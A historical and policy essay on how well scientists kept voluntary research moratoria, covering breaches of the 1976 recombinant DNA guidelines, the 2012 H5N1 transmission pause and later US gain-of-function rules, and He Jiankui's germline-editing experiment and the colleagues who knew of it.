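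Cook-Deegan calls this breach inadvertent, which is true only of its first weeks. His own appendix reprints a federal court's findings from December 1995, in a patent dispute between the University of California and the drug company Eli Lilly. The judge found that the researchers had knowingly carried on after 4 February, had kept the purified DNA when they destroyed the bacteria, and had published data from it as if they had used a plasmid certified in April. Walter Gilbert, who had led the rival Harvard team, compared the published DNA fragments with Ullrich's notebook and found that they began and ended at the same points. Gilbert was not a neutral witness, but Ullrich testified that one of the matches was very unlikely to be chance. Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory with Rutter, had approached Lilly and Genentech within two weeks of confirming the breach. His note of a call to Genentech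 on 15 March reads in part: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

The judge ruled that the university could not enforce the patent. An appeals court reversed that part of the decision in 1997 because it found that a patent examiner would not have cared which plasmid the group used. The court did accept that the group appeared to have used pBR322.

Keeping to the rules could be burdensome. In 1978 Gilbert's own group went to England to try to clone human insulin because American rules did not allow the experiment. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978), a trace of rat DNA contaminated their material, and they came back with the rat gene, which scientists had already cloned. The guidelines evidently required more than researchers would have done anyway.

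Charles Thomas of Harvard had helped to write the guidelines and said openly that the dangers were imaginary. Soon after the San Francisco story broke, the Environmental Defense Fund requested his records under the Freedom of Information Act and found that the NIH had no memorandum of agreement for his experiments. The NIH froze his grants for recombinant DNA work while it and Harvard investigated. They concluded that his laboratory practice had followed the guidelines throughout, and none of the researchers they interviewed there said otherwise. Thomas had misled Harvard's biosafety committee by telling it that the NIH was holding up his grants until it approved his laboratory. This was manipulative but did not breach the guidelines. He lost five months over the missing paperwork, which Cook-Deegan blames on Harvard and the NIH as well as on Thomas.

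In August 1980 Ian Kennedy, a virologist at the University of California, San Diego, admitted that he had accidentally cloned a virus in violation of the guidelines. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that his graduate students had been the first to raise questions. The Michigan Daily's *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended* (1980), an Associated Press report, also reports that someone had anonymously phoned Kennedy's home six to eight times over several months to say that his work was dangerous and must stop. Kennedy was suspended only until the university had secured his laboratory, from which someone had just stolen a bottle of rabies vaccine virus. He had quit by October, according to the headline of Science News' *Gene-Splicer Quits UCSD* (1980).

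Martin Cline, who headed a department at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by putting working genes into patients' bone marrow cells. He applied to the university's ethics board in May 1979. The proposal also fell under the biosafety committee, and for a time each body deferred to the other. Cline then removed it from the biosafety committee's jurisdiction by promising to cut the DNA into fragments first, so that it would no longer count as recombinant. The ethics board consulted four outside experts, who all thought the experiment was premature.

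In July 1980 Cline treated a woman in Israel and then a 16-year-old girl in Italy. He used intact recombinant DNA after telling the patients and the Israeli hospital that he would not. The ethics board in Los Angeles, unaware of this, rejected his proposal the day after he finished in Italy. Rumours spread among blood specialists that summer and reached an NIH scientist with similar ambitions. An NIH bioethicist telephoned Cline, who denied everything. On 8 September the NIH wrote to the university asking what had happened, and in October the *Los Angeles Times* published the story. Cline had broken the recombinant DNA guidelines and, much more seriously, the rules that protect human subjects. For the next three years he had to attach the investigators' report to his applications for NIH funding.

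### Why these breaches surfaced

The system of memoranda and committees did not uncover any of the three breaches. In each case people close to the work knew or suspected first, and at San Francisco and Los Angeles a journalist then made the breach public. This informal visibility exposed the breach within a year in the two cases with known dates. But the San Francisco breach came out too late to influence Congress, which was considering bills to regulate the research in March 1977. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach could have led to a stricter law. Stetten, who knew about it, worked for the NIH, which was trying to avoid such a law. His motives are not on record, but the Office of Technology Assessment pointed to the general problem that the NIH was overseeing research it existed to promote.

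These were also unusual experiments. The San Francisco group had cloned the first mammalian gene to have a use in medicine, and Cline had attempted gene therapy in human beings. Both had rivals who followed their progress closely. A graduate student who used the wrong containment for a routine experiment would not have attracted such attention, and there is some evidence that such carelessness was common. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a science writer who spent about three months in a university laboratory in 1976 and found that among younger researchers "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules." A Senate report of 1978 concluded that most scientists had followed the guidelines conscientiously, but that others had substituted their own judgement of safety for the NIH's. Breaches were therefore probably much more likely to be discovered in famous work than in routine work.

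A full and reliable account of the insulin experiment came out eighteen years after the rumours, and only because Lilly had money at stake and could use a court to make the university hand over notebooks and letters. Two official inquiries and a Senate hearing in 1977 had missed much of the story, including the letters in which Rutter and Goodman admitted keeping the DNA.

### The companies

Private firms had no grants to lose, but the better-known ones chose to follow the guidelines. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee, recalls in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent in their plans for large-scale production. The committee began reviewing such plans in September 1979.

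The threat of legislation was one reason. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and the next few years, and in early 1977 most people in Washington thought a law was inevitable. Some local proposals did become law, although the National Library of Medicine says that no federal, state or local ones did. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, had imposed a moratorium and lifted it only in early 1977, and Cook-Deegan reports similar ordinances in several other places. GAO found that some local governments required companies to follow the NIH guidelines.

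The Office of Technology Assessment gives liability as another reason for firms to comply. If a worker or neighbour sued, a court would probably treat the guidelines as the standard of reasonable care, so a firm that had ignored them would be in a weak position. Compliance was also fairly cheap for drug companies, which already had to keep their production vessels free of contamination. Firms needed universities too, and any work they paid for in a laboratory with NIH support came under the rules. Goodman's note to himself suggests that a result from an uncertified plasmid was awkward to sell.

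The committee itself had little faith in voluntary compliance. In May 1979 it voted nine to six, with six abstentions, that the guidelines should be compulsory for institutions without NIH funds, but the responsible cabinet secretary, Joseph Califano, kept them voluntary. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because members seemed to be endorsing projects over which they had no authority. Firms could withhold information as trade secrets. The NIH inspected at least one plant, but it could not have punished a company for anything it found.

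Cook-Deegan says that privately funded researchers followed the guidelines voluntarily, but he gives no figures. GAO's survey is the closest thing to a test of that claim. Only about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA research had registered a biosafety committee with the NIH. Among those committees, 73% had adopted emergency plans, compared with 41% at public institutions, and 66% had a programme to monitor workers' health, compared with 30%. However, committee chairs were reporting on their own organisations, and companies that volunteer for oversight are likely to be the careful ones. There is no evidence on whether the unregistered companies followed the guidelines. The surviving accounts mention no breach by a company that became public in these years, but companies had less need than universities to publish their results.

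### How the rules became easier to keep

As laboratories gained experience, the research came to look much less dangerous than it had at Asilomar. The biologist Alexander Rich, in remarks published by the National Academies, estimated that between 100,000 and a million experiments had been done worldwide and said that none had caused illness. Tests completed in May 1977 also showed that the plasmid pBR322 was among the safest available. The NIH certified it on 7 July, so Ullrich could have done the same experiment legally if he had waited six months.

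The NIH was slow to act on such evidence at first. Walters points out that the 1976 guidelines included no clear procedure for revising them, so that proposals to do so could look like attempts to break them. By the start of 1979 even Maxine Singer, one of the earliest advocates of caution, was worried that the rules were not loosening fast enough. The NIH had issued a first revision the previous month, and the main changes then came quickly:

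- In January 1980 it stopped requiring most scientists who used *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, to send it details of their experiments. The Congressional Research Service (1982) put this strain's share of all recombinant DNA studies at about 80%. Notifying the local committee was now enough.
- In November 1980 it lowered the physical containment requirements and abolished the memorandum of agreement altogether.
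- In July 1981 its advisory committee voted to exempt work with K-12 and a few other hosts.

By 1987 only about a sixth of the research that the 1976 guidelines had covered still needed a committee's advance approval. In 1980 and 1981, some of the organisers of Asilomar had proposed going further and turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code.

Loosening the guidelines over time probably did a good deal to keep the number of breaches down. Cook-Deegan believes that scientists would have broken the rules more often if the rules had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically doubtful. Walters estimates that the guidelines delayed the field as a whole by two or three years at most, and each revision removed restrictions that researchers had begun to resent. There was therefore never a long period when many researchers had to follow rules they thought pointless. The loosening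 was possible only because the evidence about risk turned out to be reassuring.

The same changes made breaches harder to find. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that without the memoranda, central monitoring of recombinant DNA experiments had essentially ended, and that the NIH would learn of a violation only if the institution, its committee or the scientist reported it. The office declined to say whether the small number of known violations meant that researchers were complying or that other violations had gone undiscovered.

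## The 2012 pause on H5N1 transmissibility research

In January 2012, nearly four decades after Berg's letter, a group of influenza researchers announced a pause modelled partly on the one for recombinant DNA. This case is simpler in one way, because very few laboratories could have broken the pause. But two of those laboratories had already done the experiments that alarmed people.

### The ferret experiments

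H5N1 influenza was killing large numbers of birds, and more than half of the few people known to have caught it had died. It did not spread from person to person, and virologists wanted to know whether it could become able to. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam altered H5N1 itself. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, led a group that used a hybrid of H5N1 and a human flu virus. Both groups produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the NIH, funded both studies.

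Fouchier told an influenza conference that a "stupid" experiment had produced an airborne strain, which he called "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* describes the alarmed headlines that followed. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both manuscripts. The board advises the government on legitimate research that could be misused to cause harm. In December 2011 it voted unanimously that neither paper should appear in full. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board was mainly concerned that the methods could help someone make a weapon, and less concerned about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work. The board could only advise (Epstein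 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*), but the government took its advice and on 20 December asked the journals to print the main conclusions without the details. The journals and authors agreed, on condition that a system be set up to share the details with researchers who had a legitimate need for them.

Some scientists were more afraid that the virus would escape from a lab. Both groups had worked at an enhanced version of biosafety level 3, and Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reported that many scientists wanted such experiments confined to level 4, the highest.

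### What the 39 signatories promised

Both journals published the statement on 20 January 2012. Fouchier, Kawaoka and Adolfo García-Sastre of Mount Sinai in New York initiated it, with encouragement from Paul Keim, who chaired the advisory board. The other signatories came from at least eight countries, and some worked for the NIH or the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

They pledged that for the next 60 days they would do no research with highly pathogenic H5N1 "leading to the generation of viruses that are more transmissible in mammals", and no experiments with live viruses of this type that were already known to spread between ferrets.

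The first commitment is vaguer than it looks, because researchers often can't tell in advance whether an altered virus will spread more easily. Later US rules dealt with this by covering work that was "reasonably anticipated" to produce a dangerous virus. Some scientists objected that nobody can know a virus's properties before making it. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent a risk has to rely on expectations, because the decision to start an experiment has to be made before its results are known. The 2012 statement did not mention expectations, so someone who altered H5N1 for another reason and found that it spread more easily could have disputed whether the pause applied.

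Anthony Fauci, the director of the institute that had funded the studies, said researchers had been worried about an open-ended moratorium. He thought 60 days was reasonable "as a start". Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, welcomed the pause but considered it unrealistic to expect a workable international policy in that time.

On 16 and 17 February, a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva recommended continuing the pause until the relevant authorities had clarified the safety and security conditions for further work. Influenza investigators agreed to comply, according to Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*. The pause would now end when authorities had clarified those conditions rather than on a fixed date, but the extension did not settle how many countries' authorities had to do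 so. Fauci also backed an extension when he testified to a Senate committee that spring. "The question is for how long," he said, as Luiggi reported in *Extended H5N1 Moratorium?*.

The pause had no effect on the results that had caused the controversy. In March 2012 the advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published the first in May and *Science* the second in June, both in full. Maxine Singer, who had helped organise Asilomar, said in NHPR's *Scientists Debate How To Conduct Bird Flu Research* that the pause was "locking the barn door after the horses have gone". That seems right about the information, but the pause did cover experiments on the viruses themselves, and a year without those had some value for anyone mainly worried about an escape.

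### Who had anything to stop

Fauci told Science News that only four or five research groups were doing this kind of work when the pause began, and he called it "a small slice of research" (*H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends*). Most of the 39 signatories therefore probably had no experiments to pause. The moratorium depended on signatories from a handful of active laboratories, and two of the people who ran those laboratories had organised it.

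The work would also have been hard to do unnoticed. It needed a high-containment laboratory and, in the Netherlands, a permit that set out the safety conditions. Regulators and biosafety staff were therefore likely to know what the laboratory was for, even if nobody had asked them to watch for a breach of the pause.

It is less clear how much of the work would have gone ahead without the pause. The NIH had said from the start that it would respect the pause, so researchers who depended on its grants had little choice. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported that Kawaoka's work was still stalled on the day the pause ended, because US agencies had not finished their guidelines. We can't really separate the effect of his promise from that of his funder's caution. Canada's public health agency decided in January 2012 that viruses of this kind required level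 4 containment, which would have ruled out the sort of laboratory Fouchier and Kawaoka had used.

Fouchier is a better test, because some of his H5N1 research did not use NIH money. In March 2012 the Dutch commission on genetic modification told its government that the containment conditions in his centre's permit were still adequate. For the next ten months, neither Dutch safety advice nor American funding seems to have prevented him from doing that part of his work, but he waited. When the pause ended, he said he would resume it within a few weeks, as soon as the laboratory was ready. He and the other two initiators had published a list of experiments they wanted to do, so the pause evidently delayed work they valued. Keeping his word was not his only reason to wait, though. The NIH paid for the rest of his work, and breaking a pause he had helped to start would have been humiliating.

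### The hybrid viruses from Harbin

A paper published in *Science* in May 2013 is the obvious one to check for a breach. A team at the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute in China had made 127 hybrids of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu virus. The team tested 19 of them in guinea pigs, and five spread efficiently through the air. Guinea pigs are mammals, so the first commitment would almost certainly have covered this work if the team had done it in 2012. Hualan Chen, the paper's senior author, is listed among the 39 signatories of Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2012), *Pause on avian flu transmission research*.

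The researchers said they had finished all the experiments before the pause began, according to CIDRAP's *Study* (2013). If so, they did not breach it. The publication date is consistent with their account but also with experiments done in the spring of 2012, and only laboratory records could settle the matter. In the San Francisco insulin case, such records came out only through a patent lawsuit.

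The team held off testing its hybrids in ferrets because of the pause, which counts in its favour. Ferrets are a better model of human flu than guinea pigs, and these tests were the natural next step. A strict reading of the pause would have allowed them. The hybrids already existed, so testing them would not have generated new viruses, and the second commitment covered only viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. Researchers looking for loopholes would probably have used this one. Chen's institute was also probably less dependent on American funders than Fouchier or Kawaoka was. As before, though, the evidence is the team's own account.

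David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and member of the advisory board, complained instead that a wider group, including non-scientists, should have discussed the experiments before anyone did them. He told CIDRAP that using a high-containment laboratory and respecting the pause did not address that concern. A pause that starts in January cannot stop experiments that a laboratory finished in December, even if the results are published after the pause ends.

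The pause very probably held. Neither Epstein's history nor CIDRAP's coverage mentions a breach, and the few groups able to commit one were competing for publications, so a breach is unlikely to have stayed hidden for good. But if a laboratory did research covered by the pause late in 2012 and dated it to 2013, its papers would not have revealed the breach.

### Grudging compliance, or a job done

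Berg saw "an amazing similarity" to 1974 in the sequence of discovery, expert concern, moratorium and international discussion, but Singer saw more differences. The scientists of 1974 had mostly been thinking about experiments that nobody had yet done, and they had organised their own meeting and let reporters in, whereas government-level bodies now seemed to be discussing bird flu in private.

Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist who had also been at Asilomar, pointed out that the flu researchers had agreed to stop only after a public outcry. "My view is that they're doing it grudgingly," he said. The order of events supports him. Fouchier said of the moratorium, "It's a pity that it has come to this," and the statement defended the research as important and safely conducted. But these scientists, who thought the fears exaggerated, promised to pause for two months and did so for a year. Their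 restraint is better evidence about what makes such promises hold than restraint by people who were frightened of their own experiments.

The signatories thought the pause had achieved its purpose. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013), they wrote that they had stopped to explain the benefits of the work, describe the safety measures and give governments time to review their policies. They could cite papers and meetings on the benefits, WHO recommendations on laboratory safety, and reviews in several countries. Richard Webby, one of the signatories, concluded that researchers should explain the importance of their work sooner.

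The pause met those standards, but the signatories had set undemanding ones. Researchers could meet the aim of explaining the benefits by publishing an explanation, even if it persuaded nobody. None of the three aims required anyone to find out whether the benefits outweighed the risks. *Nature* said in an editorial that the year had brought closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better accounts of safety precautions, but regretted that there was still no independent, formal risk–benefit analysis of the kind common in the nuclear power industry. Relman thought the year had produced much greater awareness, along with "some antipathy and polarization".

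### Who decided that it was over

The researchers who had promised to pause also decided when to end the pause. In October 2012 the three initiators argued publicly that researchers with their governments' approval should resume. On 23 January 2013 all 39 original signatories and one new one, Oleg Kiselev, declared the pause over. They said its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". The WHO meeting had left it to the authorities to clarify the conditions, but the researchers judged that enough authorities had done so.

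The researchers told reporters that the Netherlands, China and, in principle, the rest of the European Union were ready for the work to resume, and that Canada would allow it at biosafety level 4. They admitted that the list was not entirely clear. Japan and the United States were still deciding. Fouchier and colleagues told scientists not to restart work in undecided countries or, for the time being, US-funded work anywhere. The pause thus ended country by country, and approval from governments and funders replaced the collective promise.

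Fouchier explained that nobody knew how long the United States would take. "If this had been the Netherlands," he asked, "would the U.S. wait?" The question was fair, because an open-ended pause would have given the slowest government a veto. But waiting would have delayed the research only briefly. The US Department of Health and Human Services issued its funding framework on 21 February, 29 days after the pause ended, and Fauci had said in January that it was weeks away.

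Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible". He said that nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits, and that handpicked panellists, including scientists and funders involved in the work, had dominated the official meetings. Osterholm trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka to work safely but worried about less careful laboratories, and said his concerns had not changed in six months. The initiators had answered in October that questions about misuse and oversight applied to infectious disease research in general, and so were no reason to hold up one kind of flu experiment. That is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Ebright, who wanted someone without a stake in these particular experiments to assess them.

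### The government's own pause, 2014–17

The US government imposed the next halt. In 2014 federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax that was supposed to be inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and accidentally contaminated a milder flu culture with H5N1. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged colleagues to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a quantitative assessment of the risks. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely.

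On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause in funding for projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. An agency head could make an exception for work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

Unlike the voluntary pause, which had ended when its participants were satisfied, this one was to last until the government had completed a broad review and adopted a new policy. The review included much of what Ebright had found lacking. The National Academies held two symposia, a private contractor called Gryphon Scientific delivered a risk–benefit analysis in April 2016, and the advisory board made recommendations that May. The White House published guidance in January 2017. That December, the health department adopted matching rules, ending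 the department's pause after a little over three years. Epstein explains that the pause stayed in force for any agency that had not adopted such rules.

The funding pause could stop researchers who disagreed with it, but only if they needed federal money. It also still depended on someone recognising that a project was covered. The NIH decided that the pause did not apply to a grant for bat coronavirus research, part of which was done at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. That decision became the subject of a bitter political dispute after the Covid-19 pandemic began.

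The 2017 rules had the same weakness. The health department reviewed only four projects under them in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and turned down the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered the question said their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, the category the rules covered. Epstein concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the rules were missing most of the work, and he finds neither explanation reassuring.

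### US policy in 2026

The rules have since become much stricter. A 2025 executive order suspended federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research". On 20 July 2026 the White House approved a policy that prohibits federal funding for such research. United States Government (2026) defines it by seven possible outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, combined with the potential for serious harm to society. The definition covers any biological agent, not just a list of viruses.

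The policy also comes much closer to a verification regime than anything the influenza researchers set up in 2012:

- Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition, and their institution must certify that the proposal is accurate.
- A single independent body reviews borderline projects before an agency can fund them.
- That body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not covered each year.
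- A violation can cost a researcher or institution its current federal funding and up to five years' eligibility for more.

Not all of this was in effect when the government published it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, kept flagged projects on hold until the agency had issued its own instructions. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was planned to take effect in mid-November, but the policy sets agencies a deadline of 120 days in one place and 180 in another.

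The policy's breadth has drawn criticism. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, a slow-spreading and treatable disease, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). In the same article, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, warns that the policy could be either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks its purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease.

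Private research is still largely outside the rules. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must report potentially dangerous work it does with other funds. Institutions that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, and warned that not doing so may count against them in later applications for federal money. Stopping such research everywhere in the United States would take a new law, as the policy states.

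## The norm against editing the human germline and He Jiankui's breach of it

The norm against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo applied to anyone in the world who could work with a fertility clinic. It had no list of members and no end date, whereas the influenza pause bound 39 named researchers for about a year. He Jiankui broke the germline norm about three years after scientists wrote it down in its modern form. Of the three main cases, this is the only one in which someone is known to have done what colleagues had asked everyone not to do.

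### What each text forbade

In 2012 Jennifer Doudna's laboratory at Berkeley showed that CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, could serve as a general tool for changing DNA. It is cheap and fairly easy to use, so scientists soon worried that someone would try it on embryos meant for birth. Two groups published appeals in March 2015.

In "Don't edit the human germ line", published in *Nature*, Edward Lanphier, who chaired Sangamo BioSciences, and his colleagues objected to editing embryos even in the laboratory. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) describes the article as a condemnation of Huang Junjiu, who edited embryos that could not have developed into babies. However, Huang's paper came out later, in April. The appeal in *Science* was narrower. *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (Greely, 2019) quotes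 its request to "strongly discourage" clinical use, even in countries that might permit it, while scientists and governments discussed the implications.

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington. Its twelve organisers included Paul Berg and the chair, David Baltimore, both veterans of Asilomar. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), they wrote that laboratory research on embryos should go ahead but that nobody should use edited embryos to establish a pregnancy. They called clinical use "irresponsible" until the safety questions were resolved and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular application was appropriate. They also wanted regulatory oversight of any clinical use and regular reviews of their position. They proposed an international forum for discussion, but did not ask anyone to watch for breaches.

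In February 2017, a committee of the US National Academies was less restrictive, concluding that trials "might be permitted" if researchers met strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague". It left regulation to each country, supplemented by voluntary self-regulation. The 2015 organisers had required society to agree, but this committee wrote of "broad participation and input by the public", which a country could arguably provide without reaching consensus.

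China had its own rule long before He's experiment. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that 2003 government guidelines on embryonic stem cell research unequivocally ruled out implanting a genetically modified embryo. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* (Liu, 2020) cites a similar ban in the Chinese guideline on assisted reproduction. Neither document specified a punishment.

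| Text | Editing embryos in the laboratory | Starting a pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese guidelines, 2003 | Allowed for up to 14 days | Forbidden, but with no penalty |
| *Nature* article, March 2015 | Opposed | Opposed |
| *Science* article, March 2015 | Not part of the request | Strongly discouraged while discussion continued |
| Summit statement, December 2015 | Should proceed under oversight | Irresponsible until safety was settled and society broadly agreed |
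| US National Academies, February 2017 | Allowed | Trials possible under strict criteria and regulation |

### Whether there was a moratorium to break

The 2017 report is the main support for the view that He Jiankui had no moratorium to break. As Zou and colleagues point out, it called for neither a moratorium nor a prohibition. It set conditions instead. At a dinner in Hong Kong in November 2018, Alta Charo, a bioethicist who had worked on the report, asked He whether he understood its principles. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he replied, according to Science's *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (2019). Begley (2019), in *For Rules on Creating 'CRISPR babies' from Edited Embryos*, wrote that it was unclear whether he believed this or was trying to spread the blame.

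Greely thinks the word "moratorium" hardly matters. Scientists had said repeatedly that nobody should edit babies until certain conditions were met, and that is a temporary prohibition with conditions in place of a date. This seems right about the 2015 summit statement. It is less comfortable for the 2017 report, which a hopeful reader could take as a "yes, if" where the summit had given a "not yet". But the conditions were demanding, and he failed them so badly that the choice of word makes little difference:

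- **The gene had to cause a serious disease.** He edited CCR5, a normal gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. The embryos were healthy.
- **There had to be a medical need.** The fathers had HIV, but drugs kept it under control, and washing the sperm before fertilisation already prevents transmission to the child. His own team used that method.
- **Credible animal studies had to come first.** He claimed to have done a great many animal experiments but had not published them, as Qiu Renzong and two fellow bioethicists complained in Issues in Science and Technology's *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*.
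- **There had to be reliable oversight and public involvement.** He worked in secret, with ethics papers that Chinese investigators later called forged.

The oversight condition also meant that researchers could not decide for themselves whether they had met the other conditions. The American report could not have overridden the Chinese guidelines either. He Jiankui also knew the general objection. In January 2017, five weeks before he applied for ethics approval, he told a meeting in Berkeley that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible".

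Richard Hynes, who co-chaired the 2017 committee, said it was "straining the facts" to suggest that the report had given He Jiankui any licence. That is fair in He's case, but the committee would have found it harder to say the same of someone who edited a gene for a fatal disease, with published animal data and a lenient regulator's consent.

### The experiment

He Jiankui earned his doctorate under Michael Deem at Rice University in Texas and then worked for Stephen Quake at Stanford. In 2012 he returned to China to start a laboratory at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, with help from a city programme for recruiting researchers from abroad. He also founded Direct Genomics, a company that made DNA-sequencing machines. According to provincial investigators' findings, quoted by Chen and colleagues, he started his embryo-editing team in June 2016.

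On 7 March 2017 He Jiankui submitted his plan to the ethics committee of a private hospital in Shenzhen. In the application, he promised babies resistant to HIV, smallpox and cholera, and compared the project with the invention of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which had won a Nobel Prize. The application carried seven signatures, and the committee's chairman had once been a director of Direct Genomics. After the scandal broke, the hospital said that the committee had never met about the project and that it suspected the signatures were forged. Either a false document was enough to get past local review, or a committee led by a former business associate had approved the experiment.

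That month he began using an AIDS support group in Beijing to recruit couples in which only the man had HIV, and eight enrolled. They had strong reasons to accept. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, and many had suffered discrimination that they hoped to spare their children. The package of treatment, care and allowances was worth about $40,000, according to *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*. The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine research. The investigators found that the team had other people take the men's blood tests to get round the rule on HIV.

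The first consent meeting, on 10 June 2017, lasted 50 minutes. Deem attended, as did Yu Jun, a well-known Chinese genome scientist. Yu says he paid little attention and did not know of any plan to implant edited embryos. In July He Jiankui warned the main American CRISPR conference that "a single case of failure may kill the entire field", but did not mention that his trial had begun.

A first attempt to transfer an edited embryo failed. By April 2018 a woman was pregnant with twins, and they were born that October. The results He Jiankui presented the next month were poor even by his own standard. Neither girl had the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and one still had a working copy of the gene. Chen and colleagues also report unintended changes elsewhere in the girls' DNA.

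### The people who knew

The experiment was a secret from the public, but Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist whom He Jiankui hired, counted about sixty people outside the study who knew about it or suspected it. They included a Nobel laureate and contributors to the 2017 report.

Their reactions varied a good deal:

- Quake heard of the idea early. He says he discouraged it, then urged his former student to go through proper ethical review. When he learned of the pregnancy he wrote back, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"
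- Craig Mello, the Nobel laureate, advised Direct Genomics. He replied to the same news that the experiment risked the child's health and met no real medical need, and asked not to "be kept in the loop".
- Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician, learned in early 2018 that the project had ethics approval. He spent over half an hour explaining why it was wrong and assumed he had put a stop to it.
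- William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, spent many hours trying to slow him down and came to suspect that he had already implanted an embryo.
- Steve Lombardi, a business consultant, thought the technique too crude to use safely but looked for investors.
- Deem told reporters that he had taken part. His lawyers later denied that he had met the parents of any edited children.

Greely names several of these people and writes that none of them told anyone what they knew before the news broke. Robin Lovell-Badge, a geneticist and one of the organisers of the second summit, recalls in an excerpt from a later book by Greely that the organisers heard rumours about a month before the summit was due to open in Hong Kong on 27 November 2018.

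Porteus gave the fullest explanation of his silence in Xconomy's *JK Told Me He Was Planning This* (2018). Scientists discuss unpublished plans on the understanding that the listener will keep them private, and he thought research would suffer without that trust. The claim of ethics approval had also reassured him. Looking back, he thought he might have called reporters, gone public himself or contacted people in China, but he still did not know which would have been right. He wished he had at least asked a senior colleague for advice. Kofler reported in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (2019) that others explained their silence by saying they were unsure what He Jiankui really intended.

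Greely points out that speaking up also carries risks, since an informant may lose collaborators, gain a reputation as a snitch and even face a lawsuit. He is largely convinced that scientists should have a duty to report such work, but admits that the details are hard to work out, starting with whom to tell. Three presidents of national academies proposed an international channel for raising such concerns.

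Chen and colleagues think a report could have stopped the experiment, because the project closed as soon as the public learned of it, and they therefore consider the confidants complicit to some degree. Porteus, at least, knew before the twins' mother became pregnant. But the project closed because of worldwide outrage over babies who had already been born, and an email raising concerns from California to a university in Shenzhen might have had much less effect. When rumours spread about Martin Cline's gene therapy in 1980, they reached the NIH, which funded him and could question his university. The people who heard about the Chinese plan had no authority over it, and about seventeen months passed between the first consent meeting and the headlines.

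### The announcement and the sentence

He Jiankui had always intended to make his work public. He and Ferrell had planned to publish a scientific paper a month or two after the Hong Kong summit and give the Associated Press an exclusive story at the same time. By November he was impatient and wanted to announce the births around the 20th. Ferrell and the laboratory staff asked Quake to persuade him to wait for the paper.

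On 8 November, He Jiankui entered the project in China's official clinical trial register without telling Ferrell. Antonio Regalado, a reporter for MIT Technology Review, found the entry and published a story early on 26 November, Chinese time. He Jiankui released the AP's article and five unfinished YouTube videos the same day. Two days later, he defended the work at the summit while more than a million people watched online, and revealed that a second woman was pregnant; her child was born in 2019.

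Baltimore, who chaired the summit, spoke straight after He Jiankui. Science reported that Baltimore said scientists had failed to regulate themselves and blamed a lack of transparency. Baltimore also thought that anyone who heard of such a plan should tell someone, but Porteus was "not sure" that was right. Theיcriticism about transparency fits the public side of the affair, but He Jiankui had told dozens of people in private, and they had no channel for alerting someone who could intervene.

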